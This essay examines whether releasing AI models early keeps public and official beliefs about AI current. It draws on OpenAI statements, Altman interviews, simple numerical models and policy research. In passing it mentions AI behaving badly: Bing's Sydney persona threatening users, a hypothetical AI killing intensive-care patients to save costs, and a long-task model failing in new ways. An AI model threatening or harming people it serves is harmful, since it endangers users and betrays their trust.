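# Perception overhang: does releasing AI models early keep the public's beliefs up to date?

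## The argument for release as warning, and who has made it

AI companies usually finish a model some time before anyone outside the company can use it. Until the release, a small group of employees and testers know what the model can do, while the public, journalists and legislators judge AI by whatever they last tried or read about. Some developers argue that this lag is dangerous because beliefs that stay out of date for long enough tend to catch up all at once, and institutions then have to respond in a hurry to something insiders have known for years. On this view, releasing models early educates and warns people. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has made this argument most often, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the main test case. Public and official attention to AI rose abruptly afterward. People still disagree about whether that rise shows the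 harm of withholding models or shows that releases themselves cause such abrupt changes.

### Some terms

A perception overhang is a gap that builds up over time between what existing AI models can do and what the public and policymakers believe they can do. It may close suddenly. It is part of a larger capability overhang, which covers any ability that models have but people have not noticed or used. An accountant who knows that a chatbot could check her ledgers but has never tried it adds to the capability overhang and not to the perception overhang, because she is not wrong about what it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the larger gap when it called the distance between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". Anyone could use the company's chatbot by then, so release had not closed that gap.

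AI researchers also speak of a compute overhang, a surplus of computing hardware. If chips get cheaper for years while nobody trains large models, the first developer to use all that hardware gets a sudden jump in AI capability. A perception overhang, by contrast, can grow even when AI improves smoothly, if outsiders see little of the improvement.

Release here means making a model available to the general public. Developers can instead grant limited access, giving a model only to selected users such as security teams or paying partners. They can also practise disclosure without release, publishing evidence of what a model can do while keeping the model back. An internal model is one that a developer uses or tests but has not released. OpenAI combined several of these approaches with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. According to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead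 accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, the company let a few news outlets try a demo, kept back the full model for fear of misuse, then released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

A policy shock is a sudden rise in official attention and action, concentrated in weeks or months. A warning shot is a visible event that makes people take a risk seriously before its worst form arrives. Advocates of early release hope that a series of weak models will act as warning shots and prevent a policy shock later. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases successive models so that society can adapt step by step.

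### What OpenAI and Altman have said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument to the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he thought the responsible course was to get people, institutions and policymakers used to the technology gradually, starting early, and not to "drop a super powerful AGI" on them all at once. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman said that ChatGPT was "very weak and imperfect", that schools were already arguing about cheating, and that it was better to have such arguments while the stakes were low.

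In the same interview he admitted that the public's surprise at ChatGPT puzzled him. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier model, almost three years before, and software developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months. He said the step from there to ChatGPT "should have been predictable", and he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated" about the reaction. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back its technology for much longer than people would like, so even then the doctrine did not mean releasing everything as soon as it worked.

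The fullest early statement came a month later. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Society could decide what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The company also wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. By October 2023 the Department of Energy (2023) had a presentation on its website that reproduced the gradual-transition passage, so the argument had at least reached American officials in OpenAI's own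 words.

Altman gave the most vivid version of this argument to Ross Andersen of *The Atlantic*. In Andersen's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023), Altman said OpenAI could have kept building in its own offices "for five more years" and ended up with something "jaw-dropping". The public would then have had no chance to prepare for the shock, an outcome he found "deeply unpleasant to imagine". He had no regrets about ChatGPT and regarded it as a public service. Yet the profile opens with Altman telling Andersen about a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release. He did not think, then, that the public needed to use every model to be warned, since he was willing to warn people about some by describing them to a reporter.

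In March 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman said that to him it all felt "pretty continuous". Fridman replied that it did feel like leaps from the outside, and Altman wondered aloud whether OpenAI was doing it wrong. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said the company had chosen to talk about GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4, rather than build in secret until GPT-5, partly because "AI and surprise don't go together". He said this strategy had got the world to pay attention, take AGI seriously and think about governance before anyone had to make "a rush decision". But if people like Fridman still experienced leaps, he said, perhaps OpenAI should release in smaller steps, since its goal was "the opposite" of "shock updates to the world".

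Fridman agreed that smaller steps would be good, and Altman said, "that's our stated strategy, and I think we're somehow missing the mark." He suggested that OpenAI might release GPT-5 in a different way but had no plan ready. When Fridman joked about versions numbered 4.71 and 4.72 and remarked that people like milestones, Altman conceded that OpenAI liked them too, and that it was fun to declare victory on one model and start the next.

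Altman's concession that publishing each generation is not enough to keep outsiders' beliefs moving at the pace of the technology deserves more weight than the polished statements, because he had the most reason not to make it. He had seen the work between one model and the next, while Fridman had seen only the releases. But Fridman had interviewed AI researchers at length and followed the field far more closely than most voters or legislators, so if progress looked jagged to him, it can hardly have looked smooth to them. The exchange does not settle whether secrecy would have been worse. A single jump from nothing to GPT-5 would presumably have been bigger than any of the jumps Fridman had in mind.

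Altman repeated the case for iterative deployment, along with his doubts, to Stanford students that spring. He said in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it were to "build AGI in a basement" while the world went "blissfully walking blindfolded along". He told the students that GPT-4 was the dumbest model any of them would ever have to use again, and said he shipped models he found embarrassing because putting products in people's hands gives leaders and institutions time to react. When a student asked about deploying AGI responsibly, Altman replied that a major update every couple of years was probably too big a jump and that OpenAI would have to release in smaller steps as models grew stronger, though how to do that was "not super obvious". He also allowed that iterative deployment might one day stop being a good strategy.

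In March 2025 OpenAI tied the policy to a theory of how AI develops. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures. In a discontinuous world, AGI arrives at a single moment, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI described its withholding of GPT-2 as an example of this approach. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" because people in the field saw either a setback or a chance to learn, depending on which world they expected. It again left room for exceptions, saying it might limit some future models to trusted users or release tools that an AI had developed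 instead of the AI itself.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 discussions, immediately objected to this history. He wrote on X, as Nolan reports, that the GPT-2 launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, he argued, and none of that caution depended on thinking AGI would arrive suddenly. He feared that the retelling set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company keeps shipping until someone shows overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The passage he objected to seems to have been reworded. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted a blunter version that called the earlier caution "disproportionate", but by 7 March, when Nolan quoted the passage, the word was "outsized".

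The dispute is about what counts as iterative deployment, as well as who gets credit for 2019. On Brundage's account, a developer that describes a model, lets a few outsiders test it and delays wider release for months is already practising iterative deployment, and the public gets its warning from the description. The 2025 statement treats the same conduct as what iterative deployment replaced. Anyone who cites iterative deployment as a reason to release a particular model is relying on the 2025 statement's meaning of the term.

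Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer deploys very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal from earlier ones. Altman had expressed a similar worry at Stanford.

The phrase "iterative deployment" has since been used more broadly. In July 2026 OpenAI described how a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring before restoring it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". In this case, OpenAI's own staff were the ones adapting step by step. Outsiders learned about the failures through disclosure in a blog post, not through a release.

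### Three claims that travel together

The statements above combine three separate claims about the world outside the company: that release informs people, gives them time to adapt, and lets governments write rules early. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false.

The claim that release informs people is a claim about its effect on their beliefs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a simple version of it when discussing whether safety researchers should avoid reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it makes models more useful. He helped develop RLHF, the training method that makes models follow instructions and hold a conversation. In a passage that Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes and criticizes, he argued that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, with "faster and more abrupt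 change later as people realize they've been wrong". In the discussion under his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter applied the idea to ChatGPT, arguing that it made such an impression because perceptions of language models were so far from reality. The commenter thought that gap would have closed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejected this reasoning. It saw no clear line between drawing out abilities that a model already has and discovering new ones, so a researcher trying to remove an overhang may end up advancing the technology. If every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up. This objection concerns the acceleration that informing people may cause, and does not challenge Christiano's prediction about beliefs.

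Releasing a model early does not necessarily give people more time to adapt. A school that first encounters a weak chatbot in 2022 gains time only if the stronger one does not arrive correspondingly sooner, and the blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that releases also speed up the AI race. People can be well informed and still have too little time to prepare, or have plenty of time and waste it because nothing they see persuades them that they need to.

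Writing rules early is the most demanding response, because legislators have to notice the weak model, draw the right conclusion about the stronger ones to come, and act before those are released. Altman's contrast with "a rush decision" implies that rules count as early if governments make them before the pressure arrives. A burst of official activity right after a startling release would show that policymakers had learned something, but it would look much like the rush he wanted to avoid.

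OpenAI also repeatedly argues for deploying models because it learns how people use and abuse them. The July 2026 case rests on that reason alone. That reason has nothing to do with public beliefs, so evidence that OpenAI learned a great deal from deployment does not support the argument for release as warning.

### Was waking the public an aim?

Critics have asked whether anyone at OpenAI ever said it timed its releases so that the public would notice how fast AI was advancing and start demanding regulation. They suspect this justification was made up afterwards. The company's defenders cite the February 2023 post and Altman's interview with Loizos. Both mention policymakers, and the post explicitly mentions regulation, but both came after ChatGPT, when the public had already begun to notice the pace of AI.

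OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, published in 2022 before the launch, gives the other reason. In it, the company looked back on two years of giving developers access to GPT-3 and other models. It stressed its findings that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most and that existing tests of language models had limitations. It presented deployment as research that could not have happened inside a laboratory.

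The launch of ChatGPT does not look like an attempt to warn the public. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, reproduced reporting that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had been released. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. The official description was "low-key research preview". A company trying to warn the public would have expected a larger audience. The low guesses do fit the gradual story, since staff who thought of ChatGPT as one more small step would have expected a small response. Altman's bewilderment in January fits it too.

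The remark in Andersen's profile that ChatGPT was a way of "serving notice" is Andersen's summary. The words he quotes from Altman describe the harm of a longer silence but don't quite claim that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 to give notice. Altman came closest to claiming this when he spoke to Fridman about getting the world to pay attention, sixteen months after the launch. Most likely, OpenAI wanted people to get used to AI gradually, did not foresee how they would react to ChatGPT, and then found that the reaction supported an argument it already partly believed. It also had a commercial interest throughout. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the company, told Nolan that the 2025 statement read like "marketing" and gave OpenAI an excuse to release products without properly testing them first. Even if he is right about the motive, people may still have learned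 from the products. But because of the commercial interest, nobody should expect the release dates to follow the state of public understanding.

People also disagree about whether the public needed a product release to take AI risk seriously. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published dialogue, Oliver Habryka blamed people working on AI governance for years of advice to keep quiet about extinction risk for fear of looking like clowns. He thought open letters and articles by worried experts had finally moved policy, and could have come at least a year earlier. The other participant, who had moved to Washington, doubted that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Habryka granted that without ChatGPT and GPT-4 the experts might have been "laughed out of the room".

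## What the argument needs in order to work

The case for early release rests partly on arithmetic, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose AI capability is measured in points, and that capability and public belief about it both start at zero. Developers add 10 points every quarter, and the public believes AI can do whatever the most recently released model can do. The points don't correspond to any real measure, but they make it easier to see which parts of the argument matter most.

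If developers release a model every quarter for two years, public belief rises in eight jumps of 10. If they release nothing for two years and then release their best model, belief stays at zero until it jumps by 80. Belief ends at 80 in both cases, but with early release the largest jump is an eighth of the size and the public's beliefs are never badly out of date for long. Altman had this contrast in mind when he imagined OpenAI working in private for five years.

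The example gives such a clear result because it assumes that people learn everything a release can show them, that releases don't affect how fast AI improves, and that officials respond in proportion to what they believe. None of these assumptions is realistic as stated, so they are worth changing one at a time.

### Partial learning

Regular releases can still leave a permanent perception overhang if each one closes only part of the gap between belief and reality. Suppose each release closes half the gap, and capability rises by 10 points between releases. The first model scores 10, and people come away believing 5. By the second release capability is 20 and the gap is 15, so belief rises to 12.5. The gap keeps widening by smaller amounts until it settles at 20 points just before each release and 10 just after. More generally, if each release closes a share *s* of the gap and capability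 rises by *g* points between releases, the gap settles at *g/s* before a release and *g/s* − *g* after it. With *s* at a quarter and *g* still at 10, the gap settles at 40 before and 30 after.

Economists have studied the same problem with inflation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, tracked how consumers and professional forecasters corrected their predictions after events such as oil price shocks. Forecast errors took between six months and a year to halve, and the professionals corrected theirs no faster than the consumers. If beliefs about AI improved at that pace, two years of quarterly releases would leave the public between 23 and 40 points short of the true 80. Monthly releases in smaller steps, which Altman suggested to Fridman, would shrink each jump but leave the gap about as wide, because the limit would be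 how quickly people learn. Inflation is only a rough guide. Statistical agencies publish it every month, which no agency does for AI capability, but people can learn about AI directly by trying a model for ten minutes.

The same average gap can also describe very different publics. In one of the theories that Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested, known as sticky information, some people update completely in each period and the rest do not update at all. If half the public updates at each release, half is current, a quarter is one release behind, an eighth is two behind, and the last eighth is further behind. The average gap is still 10 points. In the rival theory, imperfect information, everyone updates all the time from noisy signals, so everyone lags a little. The inflation data did not clearly support one theory over the other. Errors shrank at similar rates after different kinds of shock,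 which fits sticky information, but forecasters did not generally disagree more after a shock, which fits imperfect information. The difference matters for AI policy because, under sticky information, the legislator writing the bill may be three releases behind.

Early release helps less if people only partly update their beliefs after each release, but it still does better than a single late release. If each release closes half the gap between public belief and actual capability, eight quarterly releases bring belief to about 70, while a single release after two years brings it to 40.

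### Faster rivals

Now suppose people again learn fully from each release, but each release also spurs competitors, so that capability rises by 15 points a quarter. Each jump is still far below 80 points. But capability reaches 120 after two years, and it passes 80 after sixteen months instead of twenty-four. The public has eight fewer months to prepare for an AI at that level, even though nobody has hidden anything. This trade makes sense for someone who cares more about avoiding surprise than about having time to prepare.

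Scott Alexander calls the loss of preparation time "burning timeline". He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty to learn to control it. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and he blamed OpenAI's spending and research as well as its products, so the shift does not measure the effect of releases alone. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* made the narrower claim that ChatGPT had served as a proof of concept for investing heavily in AI, and mentioned a Peking University professor who had just urged China to go all-in to beat the United States.

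AI progress did speed up later. According to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 16 a year afterwards. This acceleration is bigger than the one in the example. The paper attributes it to more investment in reinforcement learning, richer training after the initial stage, and maturing infrastructure. ChatGPT's commercial success presumably attracted some of that investment, but we cannot tell from the index how much investment would have come without it.

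Defenders of release can also argue that another company would soon have launched a comparable chatbot, so OpenAI only started the race a little early. In the example, if rivals would have sped up two quarters later anyway, capability after two years would have reached 110 without the early release. The release would then have added 10 points instead of 40. The weight of the acceleration objection therefore depends on when another company would have launched, which nobody observed.

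### Officials who wait

The third change is the most relevant to 2023. Suppose officials do nothing until they perceive a capability of 50. Under quarterly release, the first four models lead to no policy, and the fifth leads to all of it. Someone who saw only the burst of policy might conclude that the fifth model was an extraordinary leap, or that developers had been hiding something, even though it was 10 points better than the fourth, the same gain as from the third to the fourth.

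Withholding yields a single burst too. It comes at month twenty-four, when officials face an AI at 80, whereas under gradual release it comes at month fifteen with AI at 50. So early release buys nine months and an easier problem, but it doesn't buy the smooth adjustment that OpenAI described. Combining the assumptions makes the gain smaller still. With half-learning and faster rivals, officials act at the fifth release, when they believe capability is about 60 and it is really 75. (With half-learning, a model withheld for two years would lift belief only to 40, and officials would not act at all.)

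Political scientists have good reasons to expect governments to behave this way. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, argued that if officials weighed many signals together and responded in proportion, year-to-year budget changes would form a bell curve. Instead, most changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003 were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have. To test whether friction alone could produce this pattern, they simulated a government that received a random signal in each of a million periods. It responded fully only when the pressure passed a threshold, and carried any unanswered pressure forward to the next period. Whenever the friction was appreciable, the simulation produced long quiet stretches and sudden bursts, even though the signals followed a bell curve. They describe decision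 makers as "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting".

Jones and Baumgartner also found that the pattern appears when officials fix on one indicator and neglect the rest. In their example, policymakers had plenty of information about abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison but treated it as irrelevant until photographs came out. ChatGPT may similarly have made policymakers pay attention to information about AI that was already available. The theory does not show that it did, because it describes many decisions over many years, and Jones and Baumgartner accept that a specific outside event can explain any particular burst.

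Bursts of attention can also come from cascades, in which attention draws more attention as politicians and journalists follow one another. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, compared questions in the Belgian parliament with media coverage during the 1990s and found that friction and cascades each contributed independently to these bursts. Friction alone would suggest that pressure had been building up before 2023, but a cascade needs only an occasion that many people notice at once, such as a popular product launch.

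*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) recounts that before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, most Americans knew vaguely about the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile test that August, but none of it had registered deeply. After the launch, Congress passed a major education act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The earlier public steps had not spread the reaction out. The United States also responded to the shock by racing rather than becoming more cautious, which shows that even a timely warning does not determine what officials do with it.

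### Waiting between releases

Alexander's main objection is that OpenAI was not releasing models the way the adaptation argument implies it should. A developer that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one AI, wait until people had fully adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. But within three months of launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. OpenAI was gradualist only in that it was not building in secret and releasing everything at once.

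In the example, his schedule holds capability at 10 until belief reaches 10, then lets capability rise to 20. This removes the permanent gap however slowly people learn, but only if development waits as well. If a company stops releasing models but keeps building them, the result is again the two years of silence and the jump of 80. The objection is therefore about the pace of research, which the argument for gradual release does not address.

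Waiting for full adaptation could take a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that coding assistants took one to four years from release to reach widespread use among software developers, and that medical AI which matches human diagnosis in research often needs three to five more years before hospitals deploy it widely. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Altman gave that August, he had expected GPT-4 to reshape the software industry quickly and admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still copies and pastes to handle his email, although he has OpenAI's agent Codex to do it. These delays are a serious drawback of Alexander's schedule. They also make it hard to claim that a new model every few months gives society time to adapt.

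The best reply concerns the race between AI developers. Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, so he reconstructed it from debates he had heard. Suppose the most responsible developers are two years ahead of the least responsible and can use that lead only once. Pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would give researchers two years with systems close to the dangerous ones, while pausing now would give them two more years with weak chatbots. On this reasoning, the leaders should move quickly now and save the pause for later.

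A related reply is that fast research now might lengthen the time between a warning and the arrival of dangerous systems. At some point a stronger AI will do something frightening but limited, and it would be better for that to happen five years before the dangerous systems arrive than five months before. Fast research might use up the easy improvements, so that later progress has to wait for bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

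Alexander doubted all of this. OpenAI's lead had lasted only months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and alignment researchers told him they were already busy with existing systems. The plan also depends on companies becoming cautious exactly when they have the most to lose from it, and on governments responding well to the first crisis.

Events in 2026 partly answer the claim that nobody can risk waiting. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026, relaying Bloomberg). Days later he publicly supported "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have drawbacks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). At the end of November Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer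 Anthropic, went further. He delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and promised that the company would wait fourteen days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). On the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for continuing to build AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

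These waits show that a leading company will sometimes delay on its own, but they differ from Alexander's schedule. Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, and six weeks is short compared with the years that adaptation seems to take. Anyone who makes the race reply abandons the claim that release gives society time to adapt, and argues instead that society will not get that time in any case.

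### Getting used to it

With all the changes so far, gradual release still surprises people less than withholding does, though by a smaller margin than its advocates hope. Habituation could reverse this. Suppose people compare each new model only with the previous one and ignore any difference smaller than 15 points. If capability rises from 0 to 80 in eight steps of 10, people ignore every step and their belief stays at zero. A single jump of 80 would raise their belief to 80.

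Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* applies this worry to Sydney, the persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and threatened some of its users. Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in one, so an observer can always dismiss it as a minor bug. Sydney's threats were funny because everyone knew it could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, people made memes and songs about it, and users saw later versions of Sydney as nothing new. Engineers who investigate industrial accidents see the same process, called normalization of deviance, when staff grow comfortable with faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

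The best measurements of this kind of habituation come from research on weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than two billion social media posts in the United States and found that people judge temperatures against recent years rather than longer history, so unusual weather soon stops seeming remarkable. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative after they had stopped mentioning the weather, so Moore and colleagues concluded that people had come to see the heat as normal without adapting to it.

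An experiment on how people read climate records also supports this. Participants saw the history of a fictional town, either as winter temperatures or as a record of whether the lake froze each year, with equally strong trends in both. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports that the yes-or-no record made the effects of climate change seem larger, by 0.40 standard deviations across 799 people. *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports a follow-up with about 400 people, in which those who saw the lake data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and agreed more about when it had happened, although the trend was gradual in both versions. If AI is similar, people may respond far more strongly to a change from "computers can't hold a conversation" to "computers can" than to a long run of improving scores, even when the scores moved more.

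Unlike AI, weather isn't something people pay to improve or choose between brands of. People who use AI at work can also see whether a model now finishes a task it failed at last month, a check that people watching the weather don't have. Altman's stated aim was to get people used to AI, so some habituation means the policy is working. The finding by Moore and colleagues suggests separating cases where people have adapted to a change from those where they have only stopped remarking on it. A school has adapted if it stops worrying about chatbots because it has redesigned its exams, but not if it stops worrying because cheating has become ordinary. People may also be unable to adapt to some changes. When Altman later wrote that people can adapt to almost anything, Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this isn't true of things that kill you or leave you unable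 to compete.

What people know beforehand may matter more than the size of the steps. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients to save costs. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on. The author argues that an event warns only those who already have some idea of what it would mean, and counts ChatGPT as a warning that worked on her. If she is right, much of the effect that advocates credit to early release comes from explanation.

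### Telling the two explanations apart

If withholding models caused the policy shock of 2023, such shocks should be larger when developers hold back more capability or hold it back for longer. If release itself caused it, the size should depend on ease of access and publicity, even when the technology is old. The size of a single shock can't distinguish these explanations, because a launch moves average belief by the gap between belief and actual capability multiplied by the share of that gap it closes. A launch that closes a tenth of an 80-point gap moves average belief by 8 points, and so does one that closes eight-tenths of a 10-point gap. The useful cases are those in which only one factor changes, such as an old capability released in a form that anyone can use, or a large new capability that outsiders hear about but can't try.

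The effect of a release appears to depend on more than the technology. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* calls ChatGPT a "deployment innovation" and not mainly a technical advance. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about major model releases, found that reactions differed substantially between providers and depended on the circumstances of the launch as well as the model. But Reddit users are not typical of the public, and their feelings about a product are different from beliefs about what AI can do.

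Each kind of evidence can separate the explanations in its own way, and each has its own weakness.

| Evidence | If withholding causes the shock | If release causes the shock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of ChatGPT and earlier models | The reaction matches how far ChatGPT surpassed what people could already use | A free, simple, heavily publicized product causes a shock even with an older model inside | One launch changed many things at once |
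| Legislative record | Activity grows with the capability that had built up out of sight | Activity follows popular launches and press coverage | A threshold produces a burst under either explanation |
| Repeated surveys | Beliefs stand still during silence, then jump further after longer silences | Beliefs jump after popular launches, including technically modest ones | Many surveys measure worry or awareness, not beliefs about capability |
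| Controlled experiments | Learning what AI can do moves beliefs, whether people use it or read about it | Using AI moves beliefs more than reading about it | A short session with a few hundred people is not a national shock |
| A release that disappoints | Belief still moves closer to what the best models can do | Belief follows the impression the product makes, even away from the truth | The public may judge the company and not the technology |
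| Powerful models that stay unreleased | Officials react to disclosed capability that nobody outside can try | Officials react little until the public gets access | Disclosure brings publicity of its own |

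## Why ChatGPT changed beliefs when earlier models had not

By the time ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had been selling programmers access to models of the same family for two and a half years. The launch is therefore close to a natural test of what happens when people get a new way to use an old capability, though how close depends on when those models were released.

### What outsiders could use before 30 November 2022

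OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a programmer's software send text to a model and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). People had to request access. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, in MIT Technology Review, described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected people and called GPT-3 the most powerful language model ever. It had 175 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Anyone who read the technology press could therefore have known by the summer of 2020 that language models had advanced a great deal.

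Developers took up GPT-3 quickly. In March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day (*GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, 2021). On 18 November, a year before ChatGPT's release, the company dropped the waiting list (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in any supported country could then sign up and type to GPT-3 in the Playground, a web page for trying out models.

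On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for API customers. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Axios covered the change the same day in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Some customers had been using an earlier version of InstructGPT since January 2021.

Altman told Loizos that developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months. He was probably counting from InstructGPT's release on 27 January, ten months and three days before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November. ChatGPT was built on a slightly later model, from a series called GPT-3.5 that finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) noted a week after the launch that OpenAI had never announced GPT-3.5. Developers had been using one member of the series that year, but its catalogue name, text-davinci-002, did not indicate a new generation.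 Altman's figure was therefore right for the type of model but perhaps slightly too long for the exact one. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI also gave developers a newer member, text-davinci-003, at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

Other models stayed inside the companies. Google had described a conversational model, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021, but by autumn 2022 it was letting only small groups try a restricted demonstration. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, but it needed further training to become a usable assistant. The behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early GPT-4 in February 2023, suggests that this work was still unfinished in November.

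| Date | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens the API with GPT-3 | Developers and researchers whose requests it approved |
| January 2021 | OpenAI adds early instruction-following models | Some API customers |
| May 2021 | Google describes LaMDA | Google staff |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI drops the API waiting list | Any developer in a supported country |
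| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API default | The same developers |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude | Anthropic staff |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes its main training | OpenAI staff and, later, outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Anyone in a supported country, free |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot | People it admits from a waiting list |
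| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4, and Anthropic launches Claude | For GPT-4, paying subscribers and selected developers; for Claude, customers who request access |

### What ChatGPT added

The original GPT-3 continued a piece of text rather than answering a person. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, explained the difference to Axios. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting what would come next on a web page. InstructGPT replies that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

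OpenAI used RLHF to get from the first kind of reply to the second, without needing a more knowledgeable model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that paid evaluators preferred outputs from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. It described the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with prompts alone. The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3.

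A teacher who signed up in November 2021 and typed a question into the default model could reasonably have concluded that AI was bad at answering questions. Even with access to the model, she would have underestimated what it could do with a little more training.

OpenAI made ChatGPT by nearly the same method as InstructGPT, and the main difference was the data (OpenAI, 2022). Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. They then ranked alternative replies from their own chats with the system, and OpenAI trained the model towards the replies they preferred. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and refuse requests. It was free, and people could use it without instructions by typing into an empty box.

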